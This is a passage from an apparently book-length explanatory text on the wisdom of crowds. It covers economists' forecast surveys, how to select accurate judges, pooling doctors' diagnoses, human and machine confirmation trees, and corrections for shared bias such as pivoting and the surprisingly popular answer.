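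Averaging also helps with probabilities. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compares the survey's mean probability of a fall in output with the forecasts of its second most frequent participant, an economist identified only as number 65. The mean had the better Brier score at every horizon. At horizons of two quarters or more, number 65 did markedly worse than a constant forecast equal to the historical frequency of such falls. The mean did better than the constant forecast at two quarters and about as well at four, so even the combined forecast contained almost no information about falls in output a year ahead.

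### The sceptics' 15,455 contests

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari reach a much less favorable conclusion from the same survey. They treat each survey round's forecasts of one indicator for one quarter as a contest, with 35 participants on average. This gives 15,455 contests on 20 indicators through the end of 2020. Their benchmark is ARIMA, a common statistical method that predicts a series from its own past values, fitted each time to the previous 12 quarters.

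| Forecast | Average error, as a percentage of the true value |
|---|---|
| Winner of each contest | 15% |
| The survey's mean or median | about 20% |
| A forecaster picked at random | 22% |
| ARIMA | 31% |

The mean forecast beat most participants in two thirds of the contests but hardly ever beat every participant. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari call this performance noteworthy but say it can't justify the crowd's reputation, which they attribute to selective attention to the successes. Reia and Fontanari had reached the same conclusion from 8,650 contests. They also stress that the crowd's errors tended to be larger when forecasters disagreed more, but one should expect this when some quarters are harder to forecast than others.

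Several of these comparisons are weaker evidence against averaging than they seem, because they set the average against the contest's winner, whom nobody can pick in advance. The winner is also hard to beat, since among dozens of people someone is usually closer than even an excellent average. In Reia and Fontanari's own simulations, a crowd of unbiased, independent forecasters beat most of its members in 99.8 percent of contests but beat all of them in only 16.3 percent.

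The average percentage errors also depend heavily on a minority of contests. The crowd's error was below 5 percent in 58 percent of contests and above 10 percent in 28 percent. Contests with errors below 10 percent can therefore contribute at most 4.3 points to the overall average of 20, and the other 28 percent of contests account for more than three quarters of it. In about 3 percent of contests, the crowd's error exceeded 100 percent. Percentage errors become enormous when the true value is close to zero. If inflation is 0.2 percent and everyone expected about 2 percent, all the forecasters miss by about 900 percent, and averaging can't help. A few such quarters can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones, so the gap between 20 and 22 percent is a poor guide to the typical contest.

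Siqueira Neto and Fontanari also argue that if individual errors canceled out, lopsided sets of forecasts should have larger crowd errors. They find a correlation of only 0.03 between the two, but this doesn't show whether the forecasters were biased. A set of forecasts can be lopsided and still have its mean at the truth, as Galton's guesses did, or be symmetrical around a wrong number.

Comparing the survey with ARIMA overstates the crowd's skill, because ARIMA forecasts were generally the weakest of the statistical methods that Zarnowitz and Braun (1993) tested in *Twenty-two Years of the NBER-ASA Quarterly Economic Outlook Surveys*. The survey's group forecasts still beat more advanced time-series models in most cases. But Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir (2010), in *Predicting Inflation*, found that the economists clearly beat a forecast of unchanged inflation only for the current quarter,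 when they can use figures already published. For later quarters, the unchanged-inflation forecast did about as well as the survey.

### Errors that everyone makes

The sceptics' strongest evidence is that economists often make the same errors. If their errors had been independent and unbiased, the mean of 35 forecasts would nearly always have been close to the truth. Reia and Fontanari calculated that, in 85 percent of their 8,650 contests, an error as large as the crowd's would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring under that assumption. The economists must therefore have shared many of their errors, either because of a habitual bias or because the same news surprised them all. A decision maker who treats close agreement among 35 economists as a sign of precision will be overconfident most of the time.

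The inflation of 2021 and 2022 is a recent example. In *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026), a neural network that estimates the underlying trend of inflation came much closer to the actual rise than the survey's median did, but the economists predicted the later fall better. Someone who had switched to the network because of its success in 2021 would have had worse forecasts when inflation came down. The comparison also somewhat favors the network because its designers knew how the episode had ended, although they made each forecast using only data up to that month.

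Liu and Vasnev found that when the survey's mean was too high in one quarter, it tended to be too high in the next, which suggests a way to remove some of the forecasters' shared error. Adding half of the previous quarter's error to the new mean forecast would have reduced the root mean squared error by 14 percent for unemployment and 15 percent for real gross domestic product, leaving out the pandemic years. But economists normally answer the survey before the government publishes the current quarter's figures, so nobody could have known that error in time. The best correction using the latest available error reduced the root mean squared error by 1 percent for unemployment and by almost nothing for gross domestic product.

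### A small gain, repeated

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari are right that Galton's result was unusual. In more than a quarter of their contests, the crowd missed by over 10 percent, and popular accounts of the wisdom of crowds don't prepare readers for that. It is harder to establish whether selective attention made the idea famous, because they measured how accurate crowds are and didn't study which results people remember or retell. Reia and Fontanari call selective attention the only explanation they can find, but some people may have been impressed for the better reason that the crowd usually beats most of its members.

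They also argue that a randomly chosen economist has a fair chance of beating the crowd. This is true for a single forecast, but the finance chief needs one every quarter. Suppose a typical economist comes closer than the average on 40 percent of questions, with independent errors each time. Over ten years, that economist has only about a 7 percent chance of coming closer more than half the time. Some real economists are better than typical, which helps explain why Zarnowitz found that about a quarter of his forecasters beat the group over a decade.

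Estimates of the crowd's gain also agree more closely than the dispute suggests. In the sceptics' pooled data, a randomly chosen forecaster's average error was about a tenth larger than the crowd's. Zarnowitz, using a different measure and much earlier surveys, found that individuals' errors were about 11 percent larger. For a company that holds spare stock in proportion to its forecast errors, averaging would reduce that stock by about a tenth in the long run. The finance chief can average the forecasts already printed in her newspaper, without deciding which economist to believe.

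## Records that test selection by past accuracy

A newspaper reported that Sung Won Sohn had been the most accurate of a panel of 50 economists in the second half of 2005. According to Mannes and colleagues, his forecasts for the first half of 2006 ranked 34th in accuracy on GDP growth and 32nd on inflation. A finance chief who chose him for his past accuracy, expecting to do better than by treating all 50 alike, would probably have done worse than by picking a name at random.

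One fall from first place proves little. If all 50 economists were equally skilled, one of them would still come first each time and would have an even chance of finishing in the bottom half the next time. Sohn also did well again, ranking third of 52 economists in the same newspaper for 2011, according to his university, CSU Channel Islands (2012). But universities don't announce their professors' poor rankings, so a fair test has to follow every economist through good years and bad.

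The Cleveland Fed's *Mirror, Mirror, Who's the Best Forecaster of Them All?* (2007) tested whether past accuracy identifies better forecasters, using economists' year-ahead forecasts made since 1983. Of the 79 economists with at least six growth forecasts, 22 had a better record than the median forecast, as did 14 of 74 for inflation. These economists beat the median by less than 0.4 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. Economists who did better than the median in one year had a 47 to 49 percent chance of doing so again the next year, compared with about 49 percent by luck alone.

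This test could easily miss real skill. Suppose half of the economists beat the median in 60 percent of years and the other half in 40 percent. Someone who beat it this year would beat it next year only 52 percent of the time, because one good year is weak evidence of which half that person belongs to. Telling 52 percent from 50 would take about 2,500 pairs of consecutive forecasts. After four good years in a row, the chance of a fifth should rise to 57 percent, but the Cleveland Fed found 28 percent for one variable and 35 percent for the other. Few economists have four good years in a row, so these two figures are unreliable, but they don't support following a winning streak.

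Bad records were more informative than good ones. Two economists were significantly better than the others, about as many as luck would produce, but six were unusually bad, which is more than expected by chance. A decision maker may therefore be able to identify some advisers to leave out even when she can't tell which ones to follow.

### Averaging the best few

A select crowd is a small group of judges chosen for their past accuracy. Averaging their opinions uses the judges' records without depending on one person. *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) compared this strategy with choosing the judge who appeared best and with averaging everyone, in simulations and in 90 archival data sets that included laboratory estimates and economic forecasts. Select crowds of five were very accurate across a wide range of settings, while the other two strategies each did well in some settings and poorly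 in others.

The economic data came from the Philadelphia Fed's survey. Soll told the Fuqua School of Business that the ten economists with the best results over the previous five quarters were more accurate together than the whole panel, and that adding more economists made the average worse. Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, interpreted the published results as showing that the best crowd size is roughly 5 to 13 judges. Five is at the low end of that range, but the advice to take the top five is easy to remember and reduces accuracy only slightly.

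Most of the gain from averaging comes from the first few judges. In Soll's water bottle exercise, averaging two students' guesses cut the error from $45 to $35, and averaging three cut it to $30. According to Soll, going from one judge to two helps as much as going from 10 to 50. Stopping at five loses little of this gain, and leaving out the weaker judges may more than make up for the loss.

Whether she gains depends on how correlated the judges' errors are. Suppose the five best of 50 economists have errors with a standard deviation of 10, the other 45 have a standard deviation of 15, none of them is biased, and the correlation between errors is the same for every pair. The table gives the mean squared error of four strategies.

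| Error correlation | One of the five best | Average of the five best | Average of all 50 | Average of five of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 4.3 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 28 | 24.9 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 44 | 66.1 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 107.3 | 135 |

If the errors are independent, the average of all 50 is far more accurate than the average of even a perfectly chosen five, because averaging 50 forecasts cancels much more random error. The best five become more accurate than the full panel once the correlation between errors exceeds 0.125. Above that level, most of the panel's remaining error comes from surprises that affect everyone, and in this example they affect the weaker economists more. Select crowds therefore suit professional forecasters, who read the same data, better than they suit strangers guessing the weight of an ox.

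The select crowd also remains fairly accurate when some of its members are badly chosen. At a correlation of 0.3, a crowd with three of the five best economists and two of the others has a mean squared error of 64.2, still slightly better than the full panel. With two of the best and three of the others, the error is 75.2. A single economist has an error of 100 if she is one of the five best and 225 if she is not.

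Picking mostly good judges is also much easier than picking the best one. Suppose the records of 50 judges have a correlation of 0.5 with their true skill, so that luck accounts for three quarters of the variance in the records. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, the judge with the best record is the most skilled only about one time in seven. But of the five judges with the best records, about four on average are in the more skilled half of the panel.

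### Scoring judges by what they add

A judge who always agrees with the crowd has a good record when the crowd is right but doesn't make the crowd more accurate. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) therefore measure how much each judge improves the crowd, a method they call the contribution weighted model.

They first score the crowd's mean probability for each past event. For yes-or-no events the score is 100 times one minus the Brier score, so a perfect forecast gets 100 and a forecast of 50 percent gets 75. They then remove one judge, take the mean of the remaining forecasts and score it again. The judge's contribution is the crowd's score with the judge minus its score without the judge, averaged over all the events the judge forecast. After repeating this for everyone, they drop the judges whose contribution is negative and weight the others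 in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose three judges, A, B and C, forecast the probability of ten events. Nine of the events happen, and A and B had given each of these a 100 percent chance, while C had given each 70 percent. The tenth doesn't happen, and A and B had given it 90 percent, while C had given it 50 percent.

| | Judge's own average score | Contribution to the crowd |
|---|---|---|
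| A, and likewise B | 91.9 | +0.15 |
| C | 89.4 | +1.32 |

C has the worst record of the three but contributes the most to the crowd. Including C lowers the crowd's score only from 100 to 99 on the nine easy events and raises it from 19 to 41 on the tenth.

In the same example, weighting the judges in proportion to their contributions would give C 82 percent of the weight. The weighted forecast would score 91.3 over the ten events, worse than the plain mean's 93.2. A contribution measures how the crowd changes when one judge leaves, which in a panel of three is a poor guide to how much weight that judge should have. In a panel of hundreds, no judge gets such a large share.

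Budescu and Chen tested the model on a website where volunteers gave probabilities for current events, such as elections and business news. Between July 2010 and January 2012, 1,233 volunteers made forecasts on 104 events. Only the 420 who had forecast at least ten events could receive weights, and 220 of these had positive contributions. For each event, Budescu and Chen calculated the weights from the other 103 events.

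| Combined forecast | Average score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean of the 420 judges | 83.7 | 0.163 |
| All 420, weighted by their own past scores | 77.4 | 0.227 |
| 220 judges, weighted by their own past scores | 80.1 | 0.199 |
| The 220 positive contributors, equal weights | 86.5 | 0.135 |
| The 220 positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.3 | 0.117 |

Contribution weights gave a Brier score 28 percent lower than the simple mean's. About 17 percentage points of that gain came from leaving some judges out, and the rest came from weighting the others unequally. Weights based on judges' own scores did poorly, which is surprising because select crowds chosen by past accuracy have beaten the simple mean in other data. The cause may be how Budescu and Chen turned scores into weights.

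The weights for those 104 events relied partly on later events, which no forecaster could have used. Budescu and Chen therefore repeated the test on 90 new events from early 2012, updating the weights only as events were settled. The weighted forecast beat the simple mean on 71 of the 90. They report an improvement of 39 percent, but applying their formula from the first test to the average scores, 87.9 for the weighted forecast and 83.6 for the simple mean, gives about 26 percent. The weighted forecast did worse than the simple mean for the 16 economic events.

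### Selection among professional economists

The volunteers chose which events to forecast and differed widely in what they knew, so selecting among them may be easier than selecting among professionals. Budescu and Chen's second test used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2011. The economists gave probabilities for several ranges of inflation and GDP growth nine months ahead. Each year's weights were based only on data from earlier years.

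Giving every range the same probability scores 57.2 on this scale. For inflation, the simple mean scored 57.9 and the contribution weights 61.0. For GDP growth they scored 53.4 and 54.5, so even the contribution weights did worse than giving every range the same probability.

Skill at forecasting inflation was fairly lasting. Of the 76 economists with at least ten inflation forecasts, 20 improved the crowd's forecast in 92 percent of the quarters, 39 improved it in 16 percent, and another 15 helped in only some periods. But a good record on either inflation or growth was a weak guide to skill at the other. Of the economists, 27 percent improved the crowd's forecasts of both, 41 percent improved just one, and 32 percent improved neither.

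Budescu and Chen also tried keeping only the top contributors. The best inflation forecast was a plain average of the top six, with a score of 62.6. With fewer than 16 economists, equal weights beat contribution weights, as one would expect if the weights become erratic in small panels. With fewer than three, the forecast was worse than the simple mean of everyone. The number six was picked after seeing the results, so someone choosing the size in advance would have gained somewhat less.

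Olsson and Loveday compared these methods on forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment made between 1999 and 2013 in the American and European surveys, covering 30 combinations of place, period, variable and horizon. The table shows the mean squared error of the selected judges divided by that of the whole panel, so a figure below 1 means that selecting helped.

| Method | Average ratio | Combinations in which it beat the whole panel |
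|---|---|---|
| Top few by accuracy over all past quarters | 1.01 | 73% |
| Top few by accuracy over the last four quarters | 0.84 | 87% |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 0.89 | 90% |
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 0.96 | 87% |
| Removing judges one at a time until the panel's past error stops falling | 0.74 | 90% |

Removing judges one at a time worked best and left about ten judges on average. This method reassesses the remaining judges after each removal, whereas contributions measure each judge against the original panel.

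The gains are probably overstated, because the two contribution methods and the one-at-a-time method learned only from the previous quarter's forecasts. After one quarter, a decision maker usually couldn't have known whose forecasts for six months ahead or for a whole calendar year were right. Two successive forecasts may also concern the same year, and an economist who was right about it last quarter will usually be right about it now. The ranking that used all past quarters depends least on this advantage, and it gained nothing on average. But it also kept fewer than three judges on average, well below the recommended five.

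Huang and colleagues applied their statistical test to the European survey to see how many past forecasts are needed to trust weights based on accuracy over the simple average. With nine inflation forecasters, the statistically best weights needed about 32 past forecasts from each, and contribution weights needed fewer. With eight unemployment forecasters, the statistically best weights needed about 48, which takes 12 years at one forecast a quarter, and contribution weights needed about 40.

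### Forecasters whose lead lasts

Forecasting tournaments build long records much faster. In the Good Judgment Project, a research team's entry in a tournament sponsored by American intelligence, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events. Each season of about nine months had more than 100 questions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes how the project found its "superforecasters" by ranking everyone at the end of a season, and advises other organizers to pick the top 2 percent in the same way.

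Ranking forecasters by past accuracy works because their skill lasts. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, summarize a growing body of research showing that very accurate forecasters tend to remain so. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, add that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than anything else, including knowledge of the subject and reasoning ability, but takes a long time to measure.

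*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* reports correlations of 0.7 between seasons but only 0.13 for single forecasts, which give an idea of how long a record needs to be. If skill is constant and the seasons are equally long, the two figures imply the following:

| Questions in the record | Correlation between the record and true skill |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 13 | 0.5 |
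| 40 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.84 |

A record of 13 questions is therefore about as informative as the one in the earlier example, where the judge with the best record was actually the best only one time in seven. Record length also helps explain why the tournament results differ from those for the Cleveland Fed's economists, who made one forecast of each variable a year and had as few as six in all. Economists probably also differ less in skill than volunteers do, since they have similar training and use the same data.

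Selecting better forecasters can improve accuracy more than finding a better way to combine their forecasts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compares prediction markets, where people bet on events, with prediction polls, which combine stated probabilities. Each method was used with either a large ordinary crowd or a small elite one. The elite crowds' advantage was substantially larger than the difference between markets and polls. Part of that advantage may have come from the project putting its best forecasters in teams and developing their skills. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, studied fantasy soccer, in which millions of people pick teams of real players and nobody trains the best of them. They also found small crowds that could be identified beforehand and did better than the whole crowd.

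Often there is no record of past accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein sort signs of skill into groups, ordered roughly by how well they predict accuracy. Measures based on settled questions come first. Next is agreement with other forecasters, for example the squared distance between someone's forecasts and the crowd's, which an organizer can calculate before any question is settled. How often people update their forecasts and how well they do on tests of reasoning come after that, and credentials such as education and publications come last. Agreement scores penalize a judge for being right when the crowd is wrong, which contribution scores reward, so they can work only where the crowd is usually close to the truth.

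A short test may also help identify accurate forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's test of that name predicts more than 60 percent of the variation in people's forecasting performance elsewhere. That corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.8, which is about as good as a record on several dozen settled questions.

### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

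Doctors' verdicts are a good test of selection because researchers can give many doctors the same scans and already know which patients had cancer. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) examined radiologists' independent decisions about whether to call women back after a mammogram. The study combined these decisions by a majority vote, by a quorum, which calls the patient back once a set number of radiologists say so, and by a quorum that gives some radiologists more weight. All three rules found more of the cancers and called back fewer healthy women than single radiologists did. The paper reports that the collective also outperformed the best radiologist.

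Ralf Kurvers and colleagues (2016) examined when a group of doctors beats its own best member in diagnosing breast and skin cancer. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, the group either took a majority vote or adopted the verdict of its most confident doctor. Under both rules, the group tended to beat its best doctor when the members were about equally accurate, while the best doctor tended to do better when their accuracy differed widely.

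A majority vote among three doctors shows why. Suppose the best doctor is right 80 percent of the time, the other two are each right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 7.2 percent of cases the best doctor is right but the other two outvote her. In 9.8 percent she is wrong and they correct her, so the group is right 82.6 percent of the time. If the other two are each right only 60 percent of the time, the group is right only 74.4 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of unequal voters. The table gives the accuracy the other doctors need for the group to match its best member.

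| Best doctor is right | Others must reach, in a group of three | Others must reach, in a group of five |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60.4% | 58.7% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 71.2% |

Doctors who make the same mistakes have to be closer in accuracy than this. The best vote weights would keep the strongest doctor from being outvoted, but both weighting votes this way and following the best doctor require a good estimate of every doctor's accuracy. In its press release, the Max Planck Society recommends grouping doctors of similar accuracy, for example when two radiologists independently read the same mammogram, and says the researchers next plan to study how to measure a doctor's accuracy quickly.

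Pooling has a further benefit for patients, who rarely choose their radiologist. Professionals differ in accuracy and in how readily they say yes, so the same scan can lead to a biopsy with one doctor but not with another. *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2021) reports that pooled decisions varied less in both respects in cancer diagnosis, fingerprint analysis and forecasting. Pooling may therefore be fairer to patients who would otherwise get the worst doctor, even if the pool is no more accurate than the best one.

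A family doctor usually has to name a disease rather than answer yes or no, and each doctor may list several possibilities. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* tests ways of combining such lists on 1,333 cases. Software first matches different names for the same condition. One rule gives each doctor's first diagnosis 1 point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point, and ranks the diagnoses by their totals. If three doctors put bronchitis, asthma and heart failure first, and all three put a blood clot in the lung second, the clot gets 1.5 points and ranks first, although no doctor thought it was the most likely. Under a stricter rule, which gives second place only a quarter of a point, the clot gets 0.75 and ranks below the other three.

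*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) tested such lists on a large scale, using data from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors solve written cases. The combined list of two doctors was significantly more accurate than individual doctors, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine. Groups of nonspecialists also beat individual specialists on cases from the specialists' own fields. Choosing by credentials would have been a worse strategy here than combining opinions, although a written case leaves out much of what a specialist learns by examining a patient.

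### A machine as one of the judges

When doctors and machines judge the same cases, the most accurate judge may now be a machine. *The hybrid confirmation tree* studies a simple way of combining their judgments. A person and a machine judge the case independently, and if they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. This amounts to a majority vote among the three, except that the second person votes only when the first two disagree.

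If each person is right 70 percent of the time, the machine is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the tree is right 82.6 percent of the time, the same as the three doctors with those accuracies. A majority of three people would be right 78.4 percent of the time. The tree uses an average of 1.38 people per case, while the majority vote uses 2.42 if the third person votes only to break ties. The tree is also more accurate than the machine alone as long as the machine's accuracy is below 84.5 percent.

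The paper tests the tree on six existing data sets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos, and one on whether defendants would be arrested again. The tree beat the majority of three people in all six, by margins ranging from 2.3 percentage points for rearrests to 10.4 for one of the skin cancer sets. It needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human verdicts, and it also beat majorities of 15 people.

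But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six data sets. People and machines made some of the same mistakes, which narrowed the range in which a mixed group can beat its best member, and none of the data sets fell within that range. Someone who cared only about accuracy and knew from tests like these that the machine was better should have chosen the machine.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* defends the method on other grounds. Laws and professional rules often require a person to be accountable for a diagnosis, and machines can fail in ways their test results didn't reveal. With this method, at least one person always approves the final decision. A hospital can also adjust how readily the machine reports cancer. If the machine reports it in every case, a patient is cleared only when both doctors see no cancer, so the hospital misses fewer tumors but calls back more healthy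 people. If the machine never reports it, both doctors must see cancer before the hospital acts.

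## Crowds that share a bias, and ways to correct it

Selecting the best judges helps little if they make the same mistake as everyone else. A shared bias is the $b^2$ term in the error formula, and adding judges doesn't change it. To reduce it, a decision maker has to know something about the mistake or ask the judges a different question.

### Betting on favorites

In American football betting, bookmakers publish a *point spread*, the number of points by which they expect the favorite to win. A bet on the favorite pays only if the team wins by more than the spread. When the New England Patriots were 6.5-point favorites over the Pittsburgh Steelers, people who bet on the Patriots needed them to win by at least seven. Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, a blog post by Joseph Simmons, explains that Las Vegas bookmakers try above all to set accurate spreads, which each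 team has a 50 percent chance of beating. This makes it very hard for bettors to do better than chance.

In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) deliberately raised the spreads throughout a football season, so that favorites would usually fail to beat them, and had fans wager more than $20,000 on the games. The best strategy was to bet on every underdog. According to a University of Chicago press release, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), the fans picked the favorite 89 percent of the time. Even when the researchers warned them that the spreads were too high, they picked it 83 percent of the time.

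Simmons argues that people first ask themselves which team will win, ignoring the spread. Their answer is usually the favorite, and they rarely abandon that first impression. Experience didn't help, and the bias grew over the season. Simmons and colleagues suggest that fans explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced their intuitions, for example by crediting a winning bet to good judgment and blaming a losing one on bad luck.

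Favorites and underdogs beat ordinary spreads about equally often, so picking favorites normally doesn't make bettors less accurate. It does when the spreads are too high. Suppose raised spreads left favorites with a 42 percent chance of beating them. A crowd that picked favorites 89 percent of the time, with no other insight into the games, would be right 44 percent of the time. A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time, and always picking the underdog 58 percent. Fans who had heard the warning could have always picked the underdog without knowing anything about football, and so could anyone who trusted the bookmakers' original spreads.

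Fans who estimated the point difference between the teams, instead of betting for or against a spread, made unbiased and more accurate predictions. This supports the advice of Becker, Guilbeault and Smith to average people's estimates and compare the average with the threshold.

Asking for numbers doesn't always remove the bias, though. In *Goal-line oracles*, a study of soccer, participants predicted each team's expected goals, a measure of how good its scoring chances are. They overestimated the six biggest clubs and underestimated the others. *Goal-line oracles* describes the link between predicted and actual values as strong, but the predictions explained only 19 percent of the variation.

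Simmons later used the bias to win a contest at the Wharton School, in which participants made 239 predictions against the real spreads. All of his colleagues picked significantly more favorites than underdogs. Simmons took every prediction from a statistical model that was already known to beat the bookmakers on some games. Averaging the colleagues' opinions would have kept their shared preference for favorites, so it made sense to choose the model as a single adviser.

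### Worse than chance but better than its members

Simmons and colleagues judged the crowd by its bets and concluded that it was unwise. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalyzed the data by comparing squared errors and found that the crowd did better than its members.

Both conclusions can be true of the same game. Suppose a team favored by 8 points wins by 5, and four fans had predicted that it would win by 7, 10, 12 and 15 points, an average of 11. The average has a squared error of 36, while the fans' own squared errors average 44.5, so the crowd is more accurate than a randomly picked fan would be on average. But 11 is above the 8-point spread, so the crowd bets on the favorite and loses. A randomly picked fan would have had a one in four chance of winning, because only the fan who predicted 7 would have backed the underdog.

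The squared error of a plain average is always lower than the judges' average squared error, unless they all agree, so this result doesn't show that the crowd knows anything about football. The comparison matters to someone who must use either the whole crowd or one of its members and can't tell which members are more accurate. A bettor can also toss a coin, and needs to know whether the crowd does better than that.

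### Evidence that the average counts too often

Shared evidence can bias an average even when every judge reasons perfectly. Suppose 100 judges estimate how often a coin lands heads, and the true figure is 70 percent. They all watch the same ten flips, and five land heads. Each judge then watches ten more flips alone, and on average seven land heads. A judge who sees seven has seen 12 heads in 20 flips and estimates 60 percent. The average of all 100 estimates is also about 60 percent.

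Together, the judges have seen 1,010 flips, about 705 of them heads, which would justify an estimate of 69.8 percent. The average misses by about 10 points because it gives the ten shared flips half of the weight, although they are only 1 percent of the evidence. Adding more judges wouldn't help, since each new judge would count the same ten flips again.

Palley (2016) proposed a correction called *pivoting* in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, and later published it with Jack Soll in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). Each judge gives an estimate and guesses the average of everyone else's estimates. The judge who says 60 percent knows that the others saw the same five heads in ten, and expects their private flips to come up 60 percent heads. That judge should therefore guess that the others will average about 55 percent, halfway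 between 50 and 60.

The judges' estimates average 60 percent, and their guesses of each other's estimates average 55 percent. The 5-point gap arises because the private evidence favors a higher estimate than the shared evidence does, so the decision maker should go above the average. The *minimal pivot* adds the gap to the average once, which gives 65 percent. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes adding it twice, which gives 70 percent, the right answer in this example.

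The right adjustment depends on $k$, the weight of private evidence in the average estimate, which is 0.5 here. In Rilling's model, with a large crowd, adding $\psi$ times the gap to the average estimate multiplies its error by $1 - \psi k$. The ideal $\psi$ is therefore $1/k$, but the decision maker doesn't know $k$. The table shows how much of the average's error remains.

| Weight of private evidence, $k$ | After the minimal pivot | After the neutral pivot |
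|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.67 | 33% | 33%, in the other direction |
| 0.9 | 10% | 80%, in the other direction |

Rilling proves that 2 is the largest multiplier that never raises the expected squared error above the simple average's, whatever $k$ is. Since $k$ can't exceed 1, the factor $1 - 2k$ always lies between −1 and 1, but a larger multiplier could take it below −1. If the decision maker in the coin example thought that $k$ was 0.2, she would add the gap five times and get 85 percent. That misses by 15 points, compared with 10 for the simple average.

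Rilling compared the methods on data from 12 earlier experiments. The table gives the root mean squared error for six of them.

| What the judges estimated | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in foods | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Coin bias, all judges with private flips | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 |
| Coin bias, some judges with private flips | 12.77 | 10.74 | 9.36 |
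| Coin bias, some judges with the same extra flips | 9.30 | 8.53 | 8.54 |
| College basketball games, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

The neutral pivot beat the simple average in all 12 experiments. The difference was statistically significant in ten, although Rilling used a looser threshold than usual. The gains were large for coins, where the researchers had controlled what information each person saw, and modest for calories and groceries. They were tiny for basketball, perhaps because fans have little private evidence about games that everyone can read about.

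In hindsight, the best multiplier was above 2 in nine of the 12 experiments and above 5 in six. Rilling takes this as a sign that the neutral pivot is still conservative. But seven of the 12 experiments used yes-or-no questions, on which extremizing often helps anyway.

Pivoting needs no past records, so it suits questions that come up only once, but it depends on people's guesses about each other. If the judges in the coin example assumed that everyone agreed with them, the gap would be zero and the estimate would not change. If they guessed that the others averaged 65 percent, the minimal pivot would move the estimate down to 55, further from the truth. Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most with coins close to fair and less with coins that nearly always landed on the same side.

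### The surprisingly popular answer

Majority voting also counts shared knowledge too often. Few modern artworks sell for more than $30,000, so someone who doesn't recognize a painting sensibly guesses a lower price. A majority vote counts that one piece of general knowledge once for every voter. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals and students to put 90 artworks into price ranges. The average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, while a majority vote among the professionals had only a 10 percent chance.

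One remedy is to ask people both for their answer and for the share of other people who will give each answer. The decision maker then picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, which gets more votes than people predicted. The best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much more famous, and RetailWire reports that only a third of a group of MIT students got the question right. People who know about Harrisburg also know that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority. The rest expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Both groups therefore predict a large majority for "yes", and the real majority is smaller, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

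Prelec and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this should work in general. In the model, everyone knows how many people would vote yes if yes were right and how many would if no were right, but not which answer is right. The table compares Philadelphia with Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes if yes were right | 95% | 67% |
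| Yes votes if no were right | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

On the Philadelphia question, the yes share will be 95 percent if yes is right and 67 percent if no is right. A yes voter who is 67 percent sure therefore expects a share two thirds of the way from 67 to 95 percent, which is 86 percent. A no voter expects 71 percent, and the average across all voters is 81. Every prediction falls between the two possible shares, so the real share is always above the average prediction when yes is right and below it when no is right. The two questions have identical votes and identical confidence but different right answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

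Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced 21 percent fewer errors than choosing the majority's answer. On the 290 questions for which people also gave their confidence, it produced 24 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The reduction in errors relative to the majority vote was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge.

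These questions gave the method an unusual number of majority errors to correct. Each state-capital question named the state's largest city, which often isn't the capital. For the general-knowledge test, Prelec and colleagues chose questions so that the majority in a pilot study was wrong about half the time. The method has much less to correct when the majority is usually right.

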